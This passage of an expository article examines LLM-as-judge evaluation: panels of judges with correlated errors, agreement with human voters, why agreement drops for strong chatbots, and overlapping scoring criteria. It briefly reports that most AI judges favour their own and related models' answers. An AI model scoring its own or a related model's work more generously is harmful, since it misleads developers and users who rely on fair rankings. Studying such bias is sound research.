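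Han and Kim acknowledge that, with only nine chatbots, every judge's τ was within the range that randomly placed errors could produce. The evidence for bias therefore comes from the provider comparisons. They also disclose that they dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, and they give a logistical reason for doing so.

### Panels of judges

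If one judge can be so far off, an obvious response is to use several and combine their judgments. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, using three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They averaged the models' scores on Arena-Hard prompts and compared the resulting ranking with Arena's.

| Judge | Kendall's τ with Arena's ranking |
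|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.72 |
| Command R | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 |

The panel beat GPT-4 and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. The reported correlations fit a ranking of nine chatbots, so the panel ordered two more pairs of chatbots correctly than GPT-4 did and one more than Haiku. One of GPT-4's errors was to rank another version of GPT-4 second instead of fourth. A panel of models from several companies dilutes this kind of favouritism. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also used a committee of judges in their automated benchmark, Auto Arena, and reported a 94.5% correlation between its scores and Arena's.

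The argument for panels relies on judges making different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time and eight of the judges are redundant. A standard formula for the cases in between gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

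effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and no panel can exceed it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges would not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

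The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But a researcher needs human labels to identify the best judge. A panel is still useful without them, because on the first dataset it was better than a judge picked at random, who would be right 67.5% of the time on average. Han and Kim's results have the same pattern. The majority vote of their five judges ranked the chatbots less accurately than the two best judges did but more accurately than the median judge, even with Luna's votes included.

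Sentence pairs are very different from chatbot answers, and many of Kohli's items had divided the human annotators, so some shared "errors" may be defensible minority views. But Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 on RewardBench too, where judges choose between two chatbot answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used the same benchmark with ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open-weight models with two prompts. Together, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

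Stronger judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40), so choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. The errors of frontier and small judges had an average correlation of only 0.07, but combining the two groups didn't always improve the verdicts. By majority vote, the three frontier judges were right on 93.3% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

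Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges each compare two chatbots on 100 prompts, treating the results as 1,000 independent votes makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Each prompt should count as one observation, however many judges vote. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, counting every vote separately produced a significant difference that disappeared when each prompt counted once.

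### Shared preferences or noisy votes

Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them. In Arena's September 2026 analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. According to Han and Kim's account, the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

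Most of the twelve judges also favoured their own answers and those of related models. Arena reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that some of nine judges favoured their own and their family's answers relative to expert ratings. The size of the effect is uncertain, since only 51% of the self-preference findings that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* re-examined stayed significant against a fairer baseline. Self-preference can't be the main reason for the 60.6%, because no answer was written by all twelve judges.

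That figure could mean that the judges share preferences people don't have, or that the votes are noisy, since each battle has only one vote. Han and Kim's results have the same ambiguity. Their three cheap judges all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of battles, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent, but Han and Kim decline to call this shared judge error. They also have some evidence for noise, since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23 once the votes were averaged by pairing.

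Noise in the human votes could explain Arena's result on its own only if voters often disagreed with each other. If the twelve judges always picked the answer that most people would prefer, the result would imply that two random voters agree on only 52% to 61% of those battles, depending on how evenly the minority votes are spread across them. In the MT-bench study, two human raters who both picked a winner agreed 81% of the time. A figure near 60% is possible today because chatbots are now closer in quality, which lowers agreement among people as well.

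Arena's replacement for LLM judges suggests that part of the gap is systematic. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of its votes. It predicted votes 8% to 10% more accurately than frontier LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No model can predict pure noise, so AutoEval must have learned preferences of Arena's voters that the judges don't apply. Those preferences may not be good, but they help predict the leaderboard. On models released after its training data ended, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes.

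Having several people rate each answer makes it possible to separate noise from a real difference in preferences. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, each scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The first three rows below show the paper's average correlations between pairs of scorers.

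| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Two people | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A judge and a person | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| A judge and a person, corrected for noise | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Task quality is whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the other two criteria as subjective. On those two, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between two people.

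The last row gives the correlation between judges and people after a standard correction for noise. If judges and people had the same preferences and differed only through independent noise, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the square root of the product of the first two rows. Dividing the observed correlation by this value estimates how closely the judges' common opinion matches the people's. A result of 1 would mean that noise explains all the disagreement. The estimates of 0.58 and 0.67 allow for a substantial difference in preferences, and 0.83 for a smaller one.

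The paper also expresses these results as angles. Each scorer's ratings, after subtracting their average, form a vector with one coordinate per answer. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their correlation, so identical rankings on a common scale give 0° and uncorrelated ones give 90°. Averaging several judges' ratings reduces their individual noise and moves the combined vector towards their shared direction. If that direction differs from the human raters' direction, adding more judges eventually stops improving agreement with humans.

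To measure this, Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of judges, and a third human rater, with the average of two human raters. On linguistic acceptability, one judge was 75° from the human average and five judges together were 68° away. They estimate that an unlimited number of judges would still be 66.5° away, while the third rater was 64° away. On hallucinations, the estimated limit was 65° and the third rater was 64° away. On task quality, two judges together were closer to the human average than the third rater was.

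Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges matches a person on the subjective criteria. But the margins are small, and using five judges closes most of the gap between one judge and one person. Comparing a panel with a single person also understates the problem. Converted to correlations, the limits for an unlimited panel of judges are about 0.40 and 0.43, while the agreement among the three raters implies that a very large panel of people would reach about 0.73 on both criteria. Averaging judges can therefore come close to one more human opinion, but it remains far from the consensus of many people.

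Training on human ratings did little to change this. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models as judges on a separate benchmark of health questions. Before training, the models' scores covered about a third of the range of people's scores. Training made them as spread out as people's, but reduced the angle between the models' scores and the human scores by less than one degree.

These figures come from Indian-language questions and only five base judges, so the size of the difference may not carry over to Arena.

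## Why judges and people agree less about the strongest chatbots

Almost any rater can pick the better of two answers when one is much worse. The leading chatbots of 2026 are closer in quality than those of 2023, and their answers are also better. Both changes can lower agreement between a judge and people in several ways, only some of which mean that the judge is making more mistakes.

### Agreement by quality gap

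Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-bench about 70% of the time for the most evenly matched pairs of chatbots and nearly 100% of the time for the most lopsided pairs. These figures leave out ties, which are probably most common between similar chatbots, so the difference may be larger with ties included.

Some of the rise in agreement comes from chance agreement, which is 50% for evenly matched chatbots but 90.5% if people and the judge each prefer the stronger chatbot on 95% of questions. Agreement of 70% on the even pair gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, while agreement of 97% on the lopsided pair gives 0.68. Disagreement therefore falls by 90% between the two pairs, from 30% to 3%, but only by about half relative to the disagreement expected by chance.

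GPT-4 was also less consistent when the two chatbots were close in quality. When Zheng's team swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 98.8% of questions comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 67.5% with Claude-v1. The last figure is only slightly above the 65% for pairs of answers from the same chatbot.

Newer judges show the same pattern. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested small models on which of two school texts was easier to understand. When the order of the texts was swapped, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text in 66% of the pairs that teachers had rated closest and 96% of those rated furthest apart.

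The difference also appears when researchers compare whole systems. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used the SummEval data, in which three experts scored 100 summaries from each of 12 systems. GPT-3.5 and the experts rated the same system higher in 88.6% of all 66 pairs, but in only 63.6% of the 11 pairs that were adjacent in the experts' ranking. GPT-4's results were similar, at 85% and 61%.

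The 63.6% probably understates how well the judge did. The 11 pairings on four criteria give 44 comparisons, and in 28 of them the experts' preference was between 45% and 55%. If the experts had chosen at random on each of the 100 articles, their preference would still have fallen outside that range about a quarter of the time. Many of the human preferences may therefore be due to chance, and no judge could reliably match those.

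Removing easy questions does not always lower agreement much. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared judges with legal experts who marked AI research agents against a list of requirements. Excluding four questions on which nearly all the labels were the same lowered GPT-5.4's kappa only from 0.715 to 0.705. This may be because whether an answer meets a stated requirement doesn't depend on how close it is to a rival answer.

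### Judging the answers of one chatbot

Two studies found that judges and people agreed less about the strongest chatbots even when the judge scored one chatbot's answers at a time. The gap between two chatbots can't explain that result.

In *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot they built to answer employees' questions about personnel rules at the software company SAP. They tried ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LongT5, a small model they trained on the company's own questions and answers. One expert scored answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers then correlated these scores with those from automated metrics and two LLM judges, one using the G-Eval method and the other using Prometheus, a model trained for evaluation.

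| Spearman correlation with the expert | LongT5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.345 | 0.146 |
| BERTScore | 0.455 | 0.246 | 0.097 |
| G-Eval, usability | 0.675 | 0.217 | 0.346 |
| G-Eval, relevance | 0.569 | 0.339 | 0.325 |
| G-Eval, truthfulness | 0.726 | 0.694 | 0.452 |
| G-Eval, readability | 0.208 | 0.395 | 0.139 |
| Prometheus, usability | 0.723 | 0.386 | 0.516 |
| *Expert's average score for usability* | *2.59* | *3.32* | *4.11* |

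All the automated metrics fell from LongT5 to ChatGPT and again from ChatGPT to GPT-4. The judges' correlations fell less consistently. They were highest for LongT5 on seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, but they were lower for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT on only five. On usability, both judges agreed with the expert more about GPT-4 than about ChatGPT, although the expert considered GPT-4 better.

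The expert rated only 100 samples, and Afzal and colleagues do not say how many answers went into each correlation. If there were 100 per chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for BLEU's correlation is about 0.29 to 0.60 for LongT5 and −0.05 to 0.33 for GPT-4, so the drop is probably real. If the 100 samples were divided among the three chatbots, the drop could easily be due to chance. The drop in G-Eval's usability correlation from LongT5 to ChatGPT is statistically significant either way.

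LongT5's training may also explain the metrics' results. It learned from the company's own answers, so its wording was closer to the reference answers than ChatGPT's or GPT-4's. Overlap with a reference may measure quality better when a chatbot imitates the reference than when it rephrases everything. The same concern applies to some extent to the judge, because G-Eval's prompt included the reference answer and an instruction to treat it as perfect.

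Shen and colleagues tested the relationship between quality and agreement on 12 systems instead of three. They defined a meta-correlation, which takes three steps:

1. For each system i, average the human scores of its 100 summaries. This is its quality, Qᵢ.
2. Correlate the judge's scores with the human scores over the same 100 summaries. This is the judge's performance on that system, Pᵢ.
3. Correlate the 12 values of Q with the 12 values of P:

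M = ρ([Q₁, …, Q₁₂], [P₁, …, P₁₂])

A negative M means that the judge agrees with people less about better systems, and an M of 0 means that agreement is unrelated to system quality. For GPT-4, M was −0.96 on relevance, −0.84 on fluency, −0.60 on factual consistency and −0.53 on coherence. For GPT-3.5, the values in the same order were −0.56, −0.75, −0.81 and −0.04. With 12 systems, a value between about −0.58 and 0.58 could be due to chance.

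Seven of the 12 systems show what happened with GPT-4 on relevance, which is whether a summary selects the important content:

| System | Average human score | Average GPT-4 score | Typical spread among the three experts | GPT-4's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve-abs | 3.15 | 3.87 | 0.49 | 0.500 |
| GPT-2 | 3.30 | 3.47 | 0.49 | 0.479 |
| Pointer Generator | 3.55 | 4.71 | 0.51 | 0.425 |
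| ROUGESal | 3.83 | 4.85 | 0.51 | 0.237 |
| T5 | 4.23 | 4.97 | 0.52 | 0.210 |
| BART | 4.25 | 4.95 | 0.54 | 0.143 |
| Pegasus | 4.26 | 4.96 | 0.54 | 0.005 |

Automated metrics can have the same problem as LLM judges. BARTScore, which is based on a small language model, had a meta-correlation of −0.92 on coherence and −0.77 on relevance. ROUGE had no significantly negative values. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because ROUGE counts words and so lacks the biases of neural models. A simpler explanation is that ROUGE agreed less with people to begin with, so its agreement had less room to fall. Its correlation with people over all the summaries was at most 0.08 on fluency and 0.32 on relevance.

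A negative meta-correlation shows that agreement falls as quality rises. It doesn't show why, and at least four mechanisms could produce it.

### Range restriction

The correlation between a judge's scores and human scores falls when the answers differ less in quality, even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 0.80. With the same error, the correlation is 0.55 if the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 0.32 if they have a standard deviation of 0.25 points.

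The general formula is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between judge and human scores in the full group, r′ is the same correlation in the narrower group, and u is the spread of human scores in the narrower group divided by their spread in the full group. In the full group, a share r² of the variance in the judge's scores tracks the human scores, and the remaining 1 − r² is error. Narrowing the range multiplies the first share by u² and leaves the error unchanged, so r′² = r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²). The formula assumes a linear relationship and judge errors that are equally large throughout the range.

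Solving the formula for u gives the narrowing needed to explain a given fall in correlation. In Afzal's study, G-Eval's correlation on usability fell from 0.675 for LongT5 to 0.346 for GPT-4. Range restriction alone could explain this if the expert's scores for GPT-4 varied 40% as much as those for LongT5. That is possible, because GPT-4 averaged 4.11 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores.

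For range restriction alone to explain the fall to 0.217 for ChatGPT, the standard deviation of the expert's scores for ChatGPT would have to be about 0.24 times that for LongT5. With averages of 2.59 for LongT5 and 3.32 for ChatGPT, whole-number scores could barely produce that ratio. The expert would have had to give LongT5 only 1s and 5s, and ChatGPT only 3s and 4s. Both correlations are uncertain, so range restriction may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

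### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation saw this problem before LLM judges existed. In 2019, the organizers of the field's main annual conference compared automated metrics with human scores for 18 language pairs. For seven of them, the correlation fell towards zero or below as the organizers narrowed the comparison to the four best systems, so the metrics seemed unable to judge good translations.

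Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether strong systems were the problem by calculating the correlation between metric and human scores for every group of four or eight systems with neighbouring ranks. If so, only the groups near the top should have had low correlations. Instead, correlations were unstable in any small group of similar systems, strong or weak. For German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems.

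Correlations over all systems can mislead in the other direction. Two of the 22 English-to-German translation systems were outliers in the human scores. Removing them lowered BLEU's correlation with those scores from 0.97 to 0.81, and that of YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, from 0.92 to −0.01. Range restriction could explain BLEU's fall if removing the outliers cut the spread of the human scores to about a third of what it was. It can't explain YiSi-2's, because narrowing the range doesn't reduce a real correlation to zero unless it removes all differences between systems. YiSi-2's high correlation came almost entirely from giving one very bad system a low score.

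MT-bench has a similar outlier in LLaMA-13B. This model was in 5 of the 15 possible pairs, so much of a judge's agreement could come from recognizing LLaMA-13B's answers as bad. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating a correlation. They identify outliers by how far each system is from the median human score, because a few extreme systems would distort the average.

### Disagreement among people

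People also find close answers hard to tell apart, and a judge can't agree consistently with raters who disagree with each other. The attenuation formula describes the effect on a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of judge's scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a rater's scores that reflects real differences between the answers rather than noise. If the answers become more alike and the noise stays the same, reliability falls. The table assumes that every rater's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the judge is exactly as accurate as a person.

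| Spread of true quality | Reliability of one rater | Correlation between a judge and a person | Correlation between two people | Highest possible for an error-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 points | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In this example, the judge's correlation with people falls from 0.80 to 0.20. The correlation between two people falls by the same amount, so the judge still agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

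The SummEval results only partly fit this account. The experts' typical spread on relevance was between 0.49 and 0.54 for all 12 systems, so their ratings didn't become noisier as the summaries improved. The same noise could still have hidden more of the differences between the better systems' summaries if those summaries were more alike. On factual consistency, the experts disagreed less about the best systems, with a spread of 0.03 for one that averaged 4.96. They gave nearly all its summaries a 5, which left almost no differences for a judge to match.

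The attenuation formula treats disagreement as random error, but two people may disagree because they want different things from an answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that some items then have no single correct label. In the paper's experiments, the judge chosen for its agreement with one combined label per item performed up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for such disagreement. The problem is probably more common with strong chatbots, because when both answers are correct and complete, the choice between them is largely a matter of taste.

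### Answers the judge cannot check

A judge may also fail because it can't identify the right answer. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) isolated this problem with 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains a right answer and a wrong one, so the two have the same style and differ mainly in correctness. The researchers gave judges each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong.

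GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems themselves:

| Model | Solved the problem | Chose the correct answer as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Seeing two candidate answers helped little overall, though the effect varied by subject. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the answer pairs correctly, perhaps because spotting a faulty step is easier than avoiding one. In coding, it solved 74% of the problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly.

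Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9% on its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% on its lowest. In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to roughly 94%. The limit has largely disappeared for current judges on problems like these.

However, a 2026 judge is far more capable than GPT-4o, which wrote the JudgeBench answers, and leaderboards need judges for answers from models as strong as the judge. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on this set, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Part of Claude's drop comes from the method, which selects questions that the answering model often gets wrong. But a developer who uses a model to judge its own successor or a close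 rival faces much the same situation, which limits what the judge's scores can contribute, as a later section shows.

Human raters have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers who can't verify a hard solution may choose the longer or more plausible one. If so, a judge that gets better at checking answers will agree with people less.

### Scores that bunch at the top

If a judge gives almost every answer the top score, its scores can't show which answers are better. GPT-4's average relevance score for the Pegasus summaries was 4.96 out of 5. If it scored in whole numbers, at most four of the 100 summaries got less than a 5. Even if those were the four that people liked least, the Spearman correlation with human ratings could reach only about 0.34, because the other 96 are tied. For one system, GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries a 5 for factual consistency, so the correlation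 is undefined.

The experts gave Pegasus an average of 4.26 for relevance, which left them room to distinguish between its summaries, but GPT-4's scores were bunched together. GPT-3.5 gave lower scores than GPT-4, averaging 4.10 for Pegasus and 4.41 for BART. Its correlations with people on these two systems were 0.22 and 0.20, compared with 0.005 and 0.14 for GPT-4. With 100 summaries per system, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that a more capable judge can lose information by scoring too high.

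The experts' fluency scores were bunched closely together. They gave the BART summaries an average of 4.90, while GPT-3.5 gave them 3.57, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.11. A different judge would hardly have improved the correlation, because the experts' scores varied so little.

Bunching may also explain part of the puzzle in Afzal's usability scores. The expert gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 3.32, while G-Eval gave them 4.67, which means at least two thirds of the answers must have received a 5 from G-Eval. Scores bunched this much could still have a correlation of about 0.8 with the expert's, so G-Eval must also have ranked many answers differently from the expert.

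A scale with more steps can separate answers that all deserve a 5 on a five-point scale. Averaging several samples of the judge's score, as in the original G-Eval experiment, or comparing the answers in pairs can also separate them.

### Telling the causes apart

The four mechanisms predict different results if a researcher collects the right data:

| Possible cause | What to collect | What happens if this is the cause |
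|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | The spread of human scores for each chatbot | The judge's typical error, in points, is the same for weak and strong chatbots |
| Human disagreement | At least two human ratings of every answer | Agreement between people falls as much as agreement with the judge |
| Limits of the judge's ability | Verdicts with and without a verified solution in the prompt | Agreement recovers when the judge sees the solution |
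| Bunched scores | Pairwise verdicts or finer scores for the same answers | Agreement recovers with the new format |

None of the studies above collected all of this, but most can exclude something:

| Study | Range restriction or a small quality gap | Human disagreement | Limits of the judge's ability | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, agreement with people | possible | possible | possible | excluded |
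| Zheng and colleagues, swapped answers | likely | excluded | unlikely | excluded |
| Afzal and colleagues, usability | insufficient alone | possible | possible | partly |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 on relevance | possible | no increase in noise | possible | present |
| Tan and colleagues | excluded | excluded | present | excluded |
| Mathur and colleagues | present | possible | unlikely | unlikely |

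Human disagreement can't explain the results of the test with swapped answers, which uses no human votes. Limited ability is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 was stronger than all the chatbots in those pairs. JudgeBench uses an answer key instead of human opinion, and the gap is the same in every pair because one answer is right and the other is wrong. Mathur's results count against limited ability as an explanation because the correlations were just as unstable for weak translation systems as for strong ones.

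The best-supported explanations are that close comparisons are harder for both judges and people, and that generous scoring hides differences. There is weaker evidence that judges fail because strong chatbots exceed their ability. JudgeBench shows that this can happen, but it did not compare judges with people on ordinary chatbot questions.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) could give a clearer answer because it keeps the judges fixed while the AI agents they assess change. The main judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, each assessed 8,743 attempts to fix software bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark with its own way of grading each fix. For each attempt, the judge gave a verdict and a probability. If a judge's error rate rises with newer agents in such a study, neither human disagreement nor a crowded five-point scale can be the reason.

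### What errors on close pairs cost a ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about closely matched chatbots, because errors in judging between them barely change a ranking. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a strength difference of Δ makes the expected result e^Δ times as probable as the upset. Reversing one verdict therefore changes the log-probability of the data by |Δ|. Δ is about 0.06 for two chatbots 10 Elo points apart and 2.3 for two that are 400 points apart, so a wrong verdict on the second pair changes the log-probability 40 times as much.

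To test this, they simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. Judges that erred mostly on close pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those that erred on distant ones. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish between these two kinds of judges. The gap in how well they recovered the ranking shrank when the simulated judges agreed with people more often.

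Real judges behaved similarly. Six small models compared 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. On the readability task, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict after the two texts swapped places on only 22% of pairs, and on only 9% of the closest quarter of pairs. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of the ranking correlated strongly with consistency on the most distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on the closest pairs (0.25, which could be chance).

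Afzal's results fit this too. G-Eval's average scores ranked LongT5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same order as the expert's did on all four criteria, even though the correlations on single answers were low.

A rank correlation over 200 texts that differ widely in quality depends mostly on separating the good from the bad, and a few swaps between neighbours hardly affect it. Swaps matter more at the top of a leaderboard, where the chatbots are all close in quality. People prefer the stronger of two chatbots 10 Elo points apart only 51.4% of the time, so a judge whose bias shifts the win rate by two percentage points towards the weaker one puts them in the wrong order. The same bias doesn't change the order of two chatbots 400 Elo points apart, because the stronger one wins 91% of the time.

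Brocai and Becker acknowledge that pairs of answers that are close in quality matter more when a leaderboard compares the best models, and that their school texts may not represent chatbot answers. They suggest choosing prompts that produce answers of more varied quality. Hard prompts can do this because some answers succeed and others fail, so a capable judge can compare them more easily. If every chatbot handles a prompt well, or none can handle it, the answers are again close in quality.

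## What overlapping scores on separate criteria show about an evaluation's design

Two chatbots may have nearly equal win rates even though one is more accurate and the other is easier to read. Many evaluations, including the G-Eval experiments, therefore have the judge score responses separately on criteria such as accuracy, completeness, clarity and style. Developers can use these scores to decide what to fix, and a hospital and an advertising agency can weight them differently. But separate scores only help if each one contains information that the others lack.

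### The effective number of criteria

The natural starting point is a table of correlations between the criteria. If answers with high accuracy scores nearly always get high style scores too, the second score adds little. Eigenvalues, which any statistics package can compute from that table, turn it into a single figure. They divide the variation in the scores among factors that are uncorrelated with each other, and for k criteria they add up to k. The effective number of criteria is

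(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where λ₁ to λₖ are the eigenvalues. If every pair of criteria has the same correlation r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r and each of the others is 1 − r. With five criteria and r = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 4.6 and four times 0.1. The largest factor then holds 4.6 / 5 = 92% of the variance, and the effective number is 25 / (21.16 + 0.04), or about 1.2.

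| Correlation between each pair of five criteria | Variance in the largest factor | Effective number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 76% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 1.2 |

The effective number of judges in a panel measures how much averaging reduces error, so it has a different formula and the two figures aren't comparable.

Noise can make criteria look more distinct than they are. Suppose a judge scores the same general impression five times, with enough random error to give each score a reliability of 0.5. The scores will correlate at 0.5, and the formula will give 2.5 criteria although there is only one. To check for this, a researcher can have the judge score the same answers twice, estimate each criterion's reliability, and apply the attenuation formula from the previous section, which here gives a corrected correlation of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

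Two criteria can correlate highly and still give different results for some answers. If they correlate at 0.9 and their scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven answers that score above average on one will score below average on the other. These could include a clear answer with a dangerous error.

### Five criteria and an overall verdict

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' criteria were distinct and whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from those criteria. The study used the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, also called Arena-Hard-Auto, and four judges: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

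The judge compared each chatbot's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, rating each criterion on a five-point scale from "much better" to "much worse". It then gave an overall rating on the same scale, taking into account how much each criterion mattered for the question.

The researchers converted the verdicts to numbers and fitted a linear regression:

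overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

R² is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the fitted equation explains. A second version added the square of each score and the product of each pair, in case the judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way. It explained only two to four percentage points more.

| Judge | Explained by the linear equation | Unexplained by either version |
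|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues estimate that, on average, roughly 55% of the variation in the judges' verdicts is unexplained. They conclude that most of the variation has no known cause and that the judges do not follow their own criteria.

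Some of the unexplained variation could come from judges following the prompt's instruction to weight the criteria differently for different questions, because the regression used one set of weights for all 500 questions. Suppose a judge bases each verdict entirely on whichever of five unrelated criteria matters most for the question, and each criterion matters most for a fifth of the questions. The regression would explain only 20% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, even though the judge applied the criteria perfectly.

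Failures to read the judge's output may also have contributed. When the software could not find a score, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's scores, depending on the set-up, and for 33% of GPT-3.5's safety scores. These failures can't be the main cause for QwQ, whose failure rate was about 5% or less.

Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, a pattern Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. If all ten pairs correlated at exactly 0.93, the five criteria would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

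The high correlations seem to conflict with the large unexplained share. If five criteria correlate at 0.93 on individual answers, the regression would explain 94% of the variation in verdicts even if the judge relied on a different criterion each time, so changing weights would account for very little of the unexplained variation. The judges may have based their verdicts on something other than these criteria. Alternatively, the 0.93 may reflect differences between chatbots more than differences between single answers, in which case the criteria may be more distinct than the figure suggests.

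The choice of chatbots supports the second reading. The paper reports these correlations for a set ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent sentence will lose on all five criteria, and one such outlier raises every correlation.

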